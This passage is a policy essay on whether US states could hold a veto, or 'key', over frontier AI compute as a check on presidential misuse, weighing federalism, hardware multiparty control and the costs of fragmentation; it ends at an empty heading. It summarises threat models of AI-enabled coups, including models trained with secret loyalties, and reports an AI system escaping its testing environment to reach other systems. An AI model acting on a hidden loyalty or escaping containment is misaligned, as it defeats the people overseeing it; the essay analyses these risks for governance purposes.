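# Subnational governments as a check on national control of frontier AI compute

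## What it means for a state to hold a key to frontier compute

Frontier compute means the large clusters of AI chips that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. These clusters sit in data centers, which can draw as much electricity as a city. Each data center is in a state or province, where a county or city zones the land and a state or provincial commission usually has a say over the electricity. National governments command the armies and intelligence agencies that have become customers for frontier AI. Local control over data centers might let a state or province check national power by stopping its own national executive (the president or prime minister, with the departments and forces under them) from using the frontier compute inside its borders.

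Suppose a president orders an intelligence agency to run a frontier model over location records, bank data and social media posts to identify the organizers of a protest movement and predict where they will meet. Government lawyers have declared the project lawful in a secret memo. Most voters would object if they knew, and a court probably would too. The model runs in a commercial data center in Ohio, and the state's governor learns of the project and wants to stop it.

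The story is invented, but most of its elements are real. According to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), the US Department of War announced on May 1, 2026 that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to deploy frontier AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The executive's own lawyers first decide what counts as lawful, and they have stretched its meaning before. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recounts how an earlier administration collected internet metadata and phone records in bulk, including Americans', on a counterterrorism rationale so weak that many Justice Department officials threatened to resign. Congress ended the program with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, about fourteen years after it began.

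Those officials were themselves a check, and AI may remove it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points to the South Korean commanders who refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, and warns that software could replace the people who refuse or delay. The other checks also look weak. Companies often see little of what the government does with their models, because contracts can require them to retain no data, and legislatures often lack access to secret programs. Forethought's remedies rely on Congress, the courts, civil society and the design of the AI systems, and do not include a role for state governments.

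### Joint and alternative keys

A keyholder is a person or body whose consent is needed for a given use of compute. Keys can be joint, meaning that every holder must consent, or alternative, meaning that any one holder's consent is enough.

If three governments each hold a key to one cluster, the keys can be joint, so that any one government can stop the machines by refusing, or alternative, so that the machines stop only if all three refuse. Adding holders therefore makes the machines harder to run under joint keys and harder to stop under alternative keys. The governor in the Ohio story wants a joint key alongside the president's.

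### Where the idea comes from

AI risk researchers considered this kind of lock well before anyone thought of giving a state a key. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, called it "shareable execution control". Its simplest example is a computer that runs a program only after several users have entered their passwords. Two institutes that each feared the other's recklessness could trade such control, giving each a say in how the other used its technology.

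*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) starts from the physical character of compute. A big cluster is hard to hide, and its owner can shut people out of it, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. The paper then describes "multiparty control", in which several parties share control over whether very large jobs start. Engineers would modify the chips and their software so that a workload begins only when all the parties have signed it cryptographically. The parties might cast votes or hold vetoes, and the scheme could cover inference (running a finished model) as well as training. The paper cites a precedent in permissive action links, the security systems on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorized person to unlock them.

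Sastry and colleagues call the proposal speculative and say that only extreme scenarios may justify it. They also recognize that a veto can stop a lone actor from doing something rash but gives enormous power to everyone who holds one. A keyholder also has to know enough about a job to judge it, and the details may be sensitive. This is a serious difficulty for a state facing a classified federal program, because a governor cannot sensibly refuse a job whose purpose nobody will disclose. As possible keyholders within a country, Sastry and colleagues suggest government regulators, independent auditors or an international body, but they do not mention states or provinces.

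The fullest design since then, in Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), is for nations. It would seal each AI chip in with a secure processor that can check what the chip is doing and block it. A small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs of states, would hold a joint key, because all of them must sign any change to the rules the processor enforces. The rules expire after a set period, three months in one example, and the chips lock down if nothing replaces them, so any one approver could switch off everybody's chips by declining to sign. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of approvers, or even a single one, extend the existing rules. In the single-approver version, this power to extend is an alternative key, on the same chip as the joint one.

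Haydn Belfield, a co-author of the 2024 paper, included multiparty control in a proposal for international institutions, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which would have an authority approve training runs in advance. The comparison covers technical feasibility but not law or sovereignty.

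The proposals have become more detailed, but the engineering has hardly advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty hardware mechanisms and gave multiparty control of training runs the lowest rating, "speculative". No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who would choose the signatories, how to manage the keys, or what happens when a signatory fails to answer. The nearest thing to a working version operates inside a single organization. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for two-person authorization of sensitive operations on a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A state that wanted a key soon would have to rely on older tools, such as a building permit, a power connection or a statute.

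### Where the largest centers stand

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits, tracks 99 AI data centers worldwide with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone, without the cooling. The five largest data centers are all American.

| Data center | State | IT power (megawatts) | Computing capacity (equivalent Nvidia H100 chips) |
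|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | Ohio | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Georgia | 636 | 769,000 |

These five make up about 28 percent of the power capacity that Epoch tracks, and each is in a different state. Texas has the most sites, with 15, followed by Ohio and Virginia with seven each and Nebraska and Iowa with four each. The spread will widen. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that by 2028 the largest site will be Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts, with OpenAI's in New Mexico and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana also in the top five. Epoch expects about 80 percent of its estimates to fall within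 a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

The ranking also doesn't show where the government's own work runs. A campus can handle many workloads at once or divide its machines among customers, and a surveillance project might need only a small part of a campus.

Having a data center within its borders also gives a state little control over it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, argues that a national government that claims jurisdiction over a data center does not necessarily gain control of the infrastructure or the data. A US state is in an even weaker position because the federal government has authority over the same territory.

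### Who governs the ground

The US Constitution gives the federal government specific powers, including defense and the regulation of commerce between states, and reserves the rest to the states or the people. The states' broad authority to make laws for health, safety and general welfare is called the police power. A state can zone land or regulate a local utility without federal authorization.

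The Supremacy Clause in Article VI makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land, so a valid federal law preempts, or displaces, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can set a minimum standard (a floor), which leaves stricter state laws in force, or a maximum standard (a ceiling), which displaces them.

At the national level the president runs the executive branch, Congress writes the statutes, and the federal courts decide most of the serious conflicts between Washington and the states. Each state repeats the pattern with a governor, a legislature and courts of its own. It also has an attorney general, who can sue, and a utility commission, which regulates electricity companies. Counties and cities do most of the zoning, with powers that the state has given them and can usually take back. (Canada's constitution works differently and lists the provinces'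 powers, among them the management of electricity generation.)

In the Ohio story, it matters a great deal whether Congress has authorized the president to act. A presidential order displaces state law only when the Constitution or an act of Congress authorizes it. A president who acts against the law, or without a statute, has a much weaker legal case than one who is carrying out a statute.

Rubenstein, in *Federalism & Algorithms*, calls the division of AI policy between the federal government and the states "AI federalism" and observes that it is developing quickly and in different directions. Some lawyers think the states are already reaching too far. Kevin Frazier, writing in Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that each state's authority ends at its border and that no state, however large, may steer national matters. If Ohio's governor blocked a federal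 workload at a data center in Ohio, the action would take place within the state but its effect would be national. Much of the dispute over a state key is about whether a state's authority should depend on where it acts or on how far the effects reach.

### Four things a state might control

The earliest opportunity is construction. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group that wants to halt the building boom, lists the local tools in its *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026): moratoriums, conditional-use permits, zoning changes, and rules on noise and water. Used in time, these tools can prevent a center from ever operating, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. After that the same tools lose most of their force, because a locality that wants to close a working center generally has to prove a violation,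 give the owner a hearing and defend the decision in court, which can take months or years. Growing sites are a partial exception, since further building may need further approvals. New Carlisle, for example, has reached only 1,037 of a planned 1,925 megawatts.

The more basic problem with using construction approval as a check is that it comes too early. A county board voting on a rezoning cannot know what a president will want to run in the building four years later.

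Control over electricity can give a state leverage over a center that is already running. Before construction, a state may be able to delay or refuse the power connection. Afterwards, power can be cut quickly, since Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can shut it off to every chip in a facility from a single point. But the operator controls that switch, so the governor would have to act through a utility or a regulator, whose procedures are much slower. A center with its own generators may be little affected. Cutting the power would also stop the work of every other customer in the building along with the surveillance project, and people may depend on some of that work. *ARCHES* raised a related worry in 2020 about AI systems whose sudden shutdown would itself do widespread harm.

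Only a rule about what operators may train or run targets the use itself. Such a rule could forbid tracking peaceful protesters, for example, without restricting the building or its power supply. It can apply to a center that is already running, and cutting off a user can be technically fast, since cloud companies already suspend customers' accounts. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that governments use these companies as intermediaries that keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. They think a provider can probably tell whether a job is large-scale training and how much compute it has used. The provider can't determine finer details, such as what data went into the training, unless it can see the customer's code and data. Its ordinary records would therefore probably not show whether a customer was searching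 for dissidents or checking tax returns for fraud. Even with good information, the state needs an existing law and an agency or court to apply it to a federal customer, which would have a strong claim to immunity from state regulation.

A state can also require disclosure. It might make developers publish their safety policies, report serious incidents or protect employees who speak up. Such rules can apply to a data center that is already running, and they don't require anyone to be able to shut it down, but they stop nothing directly. Their value depends on what other people do with the information, which may arrive days or months after the event. Classified work is again the hard case, because federal secrecy rules bind the people who know most, and a provider whose contract forbids it to keep data may have little to report.

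The state has strong control over construction, but that control comes years too early to help the governor. The rules that best fit the problem depend on knowledge the state is least likely to have.

### Blocking a use and keeping the machines on

In the reverse of the refusal case, a president orders a data center shut, perhaps to punish a company that would not help with the protest project, and the hosting state wants it to stay on. The state would then need an alternative key, and almost none of its ordinary powers work as one. A permit allows an operator to run a data center, but it does not oblige the operator to keep running it against a federal order or shield the staff from federal prosecution. The state might be able to keep the electricity on, but that would not help if the company had sent its staff home.

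Hardware could in principle give a state the key it lacks. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that need a signed operating license to function, with a license from any one of several major countries being enough. Disabling anyone's chips would then require all of those countries to agree. In a thought experiment where a hosting state replaces one of the countries, Washington could no longer shut down the data center by withholding its own license. Ansari finds that proposals to share shutdown authority among jurisdictions are still concepts without a detailed design, and cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms in general would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years before enough chips carry them.

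It is also far from clear that a state should have such a key. A governor who could use it to protect a company from a vindictive president could also use it to keep a dangerous AI system running after a national safety agency had good reason to stop it. A state that can only refuse may block useful work, including work the country badly needs, but it cannot keep a system running when everyone else wants it shut down.

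## The case for giving states a key

Nobody seems to have set out the whole case for a state key in one place. Its parts come from people who were mostly writing about other subjects: researchers who worry about AI-assisted coups, James Madison defending the proposed Constitution in 1788, and law professors who study how states resist the federal government today. Together, these parts form an argument with five premises.

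1. AI can replace the officials and soldiers whose cooperation a power grab has needed.
2. The machines that run such AI are physical and have an address.
3. The states at those addresses have elections, courts and police of their own.
4. Those states already have legal powers over the sites.
5. Each independent party whose consent a president needs makes it harder for the president to act alone.

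If all of this is true, a hosting state could supply some of the resistance that AI takes away.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

People who seize power have so far needed many helpers, any of whom can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI could remove that need. A head of government could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey one person. The leader of an AI project could train a secret loyalty into systems that pass the army's security tests and later act on that loyalty. A small group could keep the best AI capabilities in cyberattack, weapons design and strategy to itself and build up its power until nobody could stop it.

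A state key would work best against the first of these dangers, because replacing a large workforce with AI takes a great deal of computing power for as long as the AI does the work. It would do little about a secret loyalty, since a governor who approved a military workload could not see what was hidden in the model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mostly propose other remedies. They want AI developers to audit their systems for secret loyalties and give several parties access to those systems, and governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

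Surveillance, planning and administration are mostly office work, which AI can increasingly do. Many of the people who have refused unlawful orders had office jobs, so replacing such workers with AI could make a coup easier. A coup would still need soldiers to hold buildings, because no country has a robot army that could do it.

### Machines with an address

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes a design for switches inside AI chips, calls direct physical control of data centers the most straightforward way to govern compute. Somebody who controls the building or its power supply can stop a model without understanding it. The owner also cannot easily move the machines. Moving Colossus 2, which has more than a gigawatt of hardware in Tennessee, would require another site with as much power.

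Computing jobs are much easier to move than the machines that run them. Model weights can be transferred as files, and a job that Ohio refuses can run in Texas if data centers there have spare capacity. A state's physical control therefore matters most for jobs too large for the spare capacity elsewhere.

### A second government on the same ground

The idea that states should guard against a national usurper is as old as the Constitution. In *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788, Madison wrote that the American plan gives the people's rights a "double security" by dividing power first between the nation and the states, and then among the departments of each. In a single republic, the people hand all their power to one government and rely on its departments to restrain one another.

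He did not think that dividing power was enough. Officeholders also needed the legal means to resist one another and a personal motive for doing so, and they should depend on their rivals as little as possible for their appointments and pay. A governor does well by this standard. The president does not choose governors, pay them or fire them, whereas the head of a federal AI safety office would probably owe the job to the president. (The state's budget is another matter, since every state relies heavily on federal money.)

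Madison had explained a week earlier, in *Federalist No. 46*, how the resistance would work. At first, people would refuse to cooperate with federal officers, the governor would express disapproval, and the legislature would pass obstructive laws. In a large state these would be serious impediments, and if several neighboring states acted together, the federal government would hardly want to face them. A real attempt at usurpation would alarm every state, and they would plan their resistance together. If it came to fighting, Madison thought the states would win. He estimated that a country could keep a standing army of at most one percent of its population, which gave the federal government 25,000 or 30,000 regulars against a militia of nearly half a million, with officers appointed by the states.

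Madison expected state militias to outnumber any federal army, whose size was limited by the population it drew soldiers from. AI could remove that limit, because software and drones don't have to be recruited. The states also no longer have militias that could outnumber the regular army. Madison's milder forms of resistance remain, which relied on the federal government's need for local cooperation. A government that depends on data centers still needs land, electricity and water, and somebody local usually has a say over them. The analogy is loose, though, because militia officers owed their positions to the states, while the people who run a data center work for a company that may have a large federal contract.

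Separate elections also don't guarantee that a governor will want to resist. According to the introduction to *Fight Back*, a series in the law and national security journal Just Security, members of Congress increasingly vote with their party and less with the interests of their state. A governor from the president's party may also put party first, and one whose state depends on the AI industry may have further reasons not to resist.

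### Powers the states already have

States already have powers over data centers, and local governments are using theirs. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed an estimated $156 billion of data center development in 2025. Many municipalities have banned data centers. Several states that want the investment have responded by limiting what their municipalities can regulate.

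The residents behind these bans worried about electricity bills, water, noise and air pollution. A governor who used a water permit to stop a spying program would be using the law for a purpose its drafters never intended, and a judge might well agree.

But states have other ways to resist, some of which require very little independence. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken (2009), in *Uncooperative Federalism*, examined programs that Washington creates and state agencies carry out. In these programs the state is a kind of servant, and Bulman-Pozen and Gerken argue that this position gives it power. The power comes partly from Washington's dependence on the state, since the federal government often lacks the staff to take over a program and cannot simply fire a state. State officials also deal with their federal counterparts so regularly that they learn how to use the system to their advantage. And they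 answer to voters at home, who may dislike the federal policy and can reward an official for fighting it.

The resistance ranges from mild to open. Some states took federal welfare money and built programs that undermined the policy it was meant to support. Others used their role in enforcing environmental law to push federal regulators into new positions. Some refused to enforce parts of the Patriot Act, the 2001 counterterrorism law, because they thought them unconstitutional. The Patriot Act example is the closest to the Ohio story because the law expanded the government's surveillance powers.

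A commercial data center with a federal contract gives a state less leverage. No state agency runs the workload, so no state employee can slow it down. Washington depends on the company, and depends on the state only for any permits and power the company still needs. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken's reasoning suggests involving the state more deeply in the federal program. They cite research on French mayors, who work inside a centralized system but have more influence than American mayors with more formal autonomy. By the same logic, state inspectors who worked alongside federal ones in every large data center would at least know what was happening there, and might restrain a president more than a governor with only an outside veto.

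States can resist Washington by withholding their help only as long as Washington needs it. Just Security's *Commandeering, Coercion, and Executive Power* points out that the constitutional rules protecting states from federal orders have no effect when Washington acts without the states' help, as the second Trump administration has done by building up its own immigration force. AI would make it easier for Washington to do without the states in other areas too.

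The same essay finds that states have done better as plaintiffs. In July 2026 a federal district court sided with 24 states, ruling that the administration had unlawfully canceled billions of dollars for schools, health programs and research. States also checked the National Guard deployments of 2025 by arguing that the president had exceeded the authority Congress granted. Ohio's governor could try the same argument against the surveillance project. The state could sue without controlling the machines, but it would need evidence, which the government would probably try to keep secret.

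### How much an extra keyholder adds

A president who needs more people's consent will probably find it harder to act alone. When the consent must come from states, the effect depends on how much compute the president needs.

Suppose five states each host one large data center, and each would refuse an abusive job half the time, independently of the others. A job that needs all five centers goes ahead about 3 percent of the time, because all five states must consent. A job that needs any three goes ahead half the time. A job that fits in a single center goes ahead about 97 percent of the time, because it is blocked only when all five states refuse. Each state holds a joint key to its own machines, but for a small job the five keys are alternative keys, so adding a sixth state makes the job easier to place.

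So state keys would work best against something like the wholesale replacement of a government's workforce, and worst against a single modest-sized surveillance project. The case for them also assumes that states decide independently. If the five governors belong to the same party and follow the same president, five keys may provide little more protection than one.

Madison warned in *The Federalist 51* that an executive with an absolute veto over legislation might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Both worries apply to a governor with a key. A key that could only delay a computing job until a court or Congress had reviewed it would be less dangerous if a governor abused it, and would still prevent the president from acting quickly or in secret.

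### States as oppressors

The phrase "states' rights" reminds many Americans of Orval Faubus, the Arkansas governor who defended school segregation. Just Security acknowledges this history but counters with the states that resisted the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which required the return of people who had escaped slavery. Both examples are fair, and they show that states can use their power to resist for good or ill, so they give no reason to expect that the next governor to use it will use it well.

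Recent evidence about states is not especially reassuring. *Agonistic Federalism*, in the *Texas Law Review*, cites Jacob Grumbach's finding that states can be incubators of anti-democratic tactics, and Miriam Seifter's work on how gerrymandered state legislatures distort what voters want. These findings fit Madison's view that a majority can oppress a minority more easily in a small society than in a large one. He predicted that majorities in Rhode Island would do so repeatedly if the state were left to itself.

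His remedy was a large republic, with so many different groups and interests that an unjust majority of the whole country would seldom form. A state key fits that reasoning only if the federal government, which answers to the larger society, keeps its own power to restrain the states. A joint key helps here because it lets a state refuse a federal job without giving it any machines to run jobs of its own. But a refusal can itself be oppressive. If the Justice Department used a frontier model to search a state's voting records for racial discrimination, that state would have a strong reason to block the search by withholding its key. Any workable version would need an exception for enforcing civil rights against the state, and a court to decide when the exception applied.

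### Who defends state authority over AI

State authority over AI has many defenders on the left and the right. Most argue for it on grounds of consumer protection, safety or local control, and few consider the risk of a coup.

On the left, AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* argues that AI is increasing the power of bosses, landlords and corporations over workers and tenants, and that communities need local authority to protect themselves. It treats regulating AI and regulating data centers as one task. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, warns that preemption could entrench the industry's power. It wants Congress to set a strong federal floor, including bans on the most dangerous uses of AI, and leave states free to act. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* argues that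 states have passed meaningful consumer protections where Congress has failed to.

Conservatives who defend state AI laws often start with protecting children. Cochrane (2025), in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, defends state laws on children's online safety, privacy and the cloning of musicians' voices. He notes that 40 state attorneys general from both parties opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Other Republicans, including Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy, opposed preemption as federal overreach, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025).

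Both camps argue that states are useful for testing policy. Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* calls the states laboratories, as Cochrane does. The reason, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), is that when a technology changes quickly, trying several policies may be worth more than having a uniform one.

There is less agreement on frontier AI. Cochrane would let Congress block state bills that follow California's and Colorado's approach and that impose what he calls "doomer" standards on the rest of the country. He wants states to protect children from chatbots, but he is much less keen on them regulating AI because of its largest risks. A state key would be far more drastic than the laws he already wants to limit.

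An opinion piece in the conservative outlet The Blaze, *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act Hides a Big Ugly AI Betrayal*, comes closest to the power argument. It warns of mass surveillance and "digital tyranny" and argues that states have a duty to defend liberty if federal leaders will not. But it asks for state regulation and does not propose requiring a state's approval for what the federal government runs.

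No one appears to have published a proposal for a formal state key over compute. The four institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* are all national or international. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for open negotiation between the states and Washington, and for governing data centers somewhat as the country governs railroads and electricity. This would give states a say in decisions, but not necessarily the power to block them.

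The proposal closest to state licensing would work against a hosting state's veto. In *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy*, Hodges, also writing from Heritage, suggests that a company could charter an AI model under one state's law, with minimum federal protections to prevent a race to the bottom. Other states could not impose conflicting or stricter rules on the issues the charter covered. This is an alternative key, since one state's approval is enough for the whole country. If Texas chartered a model and the company ran it in Ohio, Ohio's governor would have to accept Texas's terms on everything in the charter.

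## The case for one national authority, and the cost of fragmentation

Hodges's charter would let Texas set the terms on which a model runs in Ohio. A state key could let Ohio stop work that the other 49 states wanted done. People who think the national government should control frontier AI have reasons to object to both.

### Why the decision might belong to the nation

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act to strengthen oversight of advanced AI. Their op-ed, Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that Americans' protection from AI risks should not depend on where they live, because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50. In the press release for the bill, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's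 *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), cosponsor Erin Houchin of Indiana cites an incident from the same week in which an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment and reached other systems. A system that can do that could reach computers in another state within seconds.

Even some defenders of state authority accept this reasoning for the largest risks. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a debate on December 1 in which Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed broad preemption. He wanted states to keep their authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, but he assigned catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. (He doesn't seem to want Utah to wait for Washington, since his own bill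 would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents.)

Defense and foreign policy are national too, and they demand expertise that states mostly lack. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that any serious regulation of frontier AI will almost certainly have to be federal, because no state can match the federal government's staff, money or constitutional role in national security. He gives the example of Illinois, which will require large developers to get independent audits. Developers pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete for business by being lenient, and the law gives Illinois no explicit power to write rules against this. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licenses of bad ones. A governor with a key would face the same shortage of expertise when trying to tell a dangerous computing job from a harmless one.

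Houchin said she supported an earlier draft because fifty different state laws could make the country fall behind China (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). She was talking about the burden on companies. A key would raise a more direct problem for foreign policy, because if Washington promised computing power to an ally under attack, a governor could break the promise.

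A state veto is also open to a democratic objection. Ohio's governor answers to Ohio's voters, who are less than 4 percent of the country. If the governor blocks a federal computing job that would have protected everyone, most of the people harmed have no vote in Ohio. The president at least answers to a national electorate. *Which States Will Win the AI Race?*, an essay on data center policy, makes a similar complaint about local fights over construction, where some of the affected interests have no local representation.

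I think the objection is strongest for defense and weakest for surveillance of Americans.

When the compute is used for domestic surveillance, many of the people at risk live and vote in the hosting state. The argument also supports national law more than it supports presidential discretion, since Congress represents the whole country too.

### Hold-up

A governor might also block a computing job to get paid for allowing it. Economists call this hold-up. Once someone has made an investment that is expensive to move, anyone who can block its use can demand better terms.

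Suppose a company has spent $20 billion on a campus, and moving the work elsewhere would cost $3 billion. Before construction, the company could have responded to an excessive demand by building in another state. Afterwards, the host state can demand anything up to $3 billion, and the company does better to pay than to move. The demand need not be about AI. For example, if the federal government is the customer, the governor might ask it to fund a highway.

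The problem gets worse when several states each hold a veto. A federal computing job might be worth $4 billion to the country and need data center campuses in five states. Each state can block the job, so each may hold out for a large share. If every state demands $1 billion, the total is $5 billion and the job doesn't happen, even though a cheaper deal would have left everyone better off.

Local governments already bargain with developers. *Which States Will Win the AI Race?* reports that the city council of Festus, Missouri, obtained $5 million for a fire station, improvements to the water system and annual payments in the millions from the developer of a $6 billion data center. (Voters still removed half the council, largely because residents felt nobody had consulted them.) The deal was ordinary bargaining, because the developer could still walk away. A state that held a key to a working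 data center could bargain when the developer could no longer walk away.

Developers would anticipate this and ask for a promise before they built. A state that badly wanted the investment might promise never to use its key.

### Moving to the laxest state

Critics of state AI laws usually complain that these laws form a "patchwork". The word covers three separate problems: data centers may move to the state with the weakest rules, too many vetoes may slow the response to an emergency, and developers may face conflicting duties.

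States compete for data centers. Virginia gave them a tax break in its distressed counties in 2008, then extended it to every county in 2010 after losing an Apple project to North Carolina. Texas limits what its counties can block, and *Which States Will Win the AI Race?* credits the state's friendliness to development for attracting projects such as Stargate's campus in Abilene.

These examples concern taxes and permits, and they don't show that companies move data centers to escape frontier safety laws. Moving a data center would probably achieve little, because those laws put duties on developers, including those based in other states. A key attached to the building is much easier to avoid, because the company, or the federal agency that hires it, can use a building somewhere else.

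Competition among states does not always weaken the rules. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 28 data center laws that states enacted in the first half of 2026, many of which increased state control. Alabama now reviews large power contracts, and Washington and Maine cut back tax breaks. Some states evidently think they can ask more of data centers without losing the industry.

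### Too many vetoes in an emergency

On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model because of concerns about the model's cyber capabilities. The administration used export controls, and no state had a say in the decision. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely.

Joint keys would not have slowed this order, because they cannot keep a system running. They would matter in an emergency that required the machines to run. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says Mythos, a related Anthropic model, can reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems. Suppose a hostile government began attacking hospitals with a similar model, and Washington wanted to use five campuses in five states to find and fix the weaknesses first.

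If each of five governors has a 90 percent chance of consenting within a day, independently of the others, the chance that all five do so is 59 percent. With ten governors, it falls to 35 percent. A governor might take longer than a day without acting in bad faith, for example because of travel or because a lawyer needs to read the request.

The example is hypothetical, and existing frontier safety laws give states no such veto. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. CSIS finds no such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. The danger of delay is therefore a reason to design a key carefully, but a weak objection to the laws that states have passed.

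Acting quickly also has dangers. Bullock criticizes the Fable order because the government improvised, relied on powers not designed for AI, and gave the company no due process. He wants national authority to rest on a statute, with an agency that has prepared in advance. A president's power to act alone on a secret memo falls far short of that standard.

### Conflicting duties

The best-documented complaint about frontier safety laws concerns the differences between New York's and California's. Omaar (2026), in *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation*, points out that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York also charges large developers to fund its oversight office and requires them to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company. California does neither, and a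 filing in one state does not satisfy the other's requirements.

This duplication is annoying, but a developer can obey both laws by reporting to both states within 72 hours. In a real conflict, obeying one law would mean breaking another. In the debate that Keith reports, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave an example that is closer to a real conflict. He cited online safety rules that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it.

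State frontier AI laws could have diverged much further. In July 2025 Carnegie Endowment warned that very different state approaches might create a compliance patchwork. At the time, New York's bill would have barred the release of some risky models. Negotiators then changed it, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* says they designed the changes to match many of California's provisions. Illinois followed in 2026 with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Its definition of catastrophic risk is nearly identical to California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

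Bullock calls the transparency provisions of the three laws "substantially identical" and notes that the federal draft copied some of California's almost word for word. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the states coordinated deliberately. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the result as a de facto national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism".

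Some differences remain among the three state laws. New York's maximum penalty for repeat violations is $3 million, compared with $1 million in California, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The largest difference is that Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, while California and New York dropped the mandatory audits that were in earlier versions of their bills. A developer that buys the audit can still comply with all three laws.

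The frontier laws mostly copy one another. But a fourth state is free to depart from the pattern, and Bullock expects states to pass more ambitious laws as the risks become harder to deny.

### Counting the laws

Both sides quote the number of state AI bills, which is a poor measure of what developers have to obey. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 bills in 2025, of which 144, or 12 percent, became law. More than four-fifths of the new laws impose no specific mandate on private AI developers or deployers.

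| What the law does | Laws enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Targets particular misuses, mostly deepfakes | 67 |
| Puts specific mandates on private developers or deployers | 28 |
| Contains no mandate, such as a law creating a study group | 27 |
| Puts mandates only on government | 22 |

Only two of the 144 were frontier safety laws, in California and New York.

The totals depend heavily on definitions. MultiState's tracker covers self-driving cars, facial recognition and money for AI education, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 589 bills aimed at the private sector that year, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). Brennen's group at New York University counted 159 AI laws in 2025, somewhat more than MultiState did.

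By Brennen's count, states enacted 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, down from 121 in the same period of 2025, and the number of states enacting them fell from 39 to 29. Illinois was the only state to pass a full frontier safety law, which its governor signed in July. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections. The Illinois law brought the number of states with full frontier laws to three, far fewer than the fifty that Houchin and others warn about.

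### What the patchwork costs

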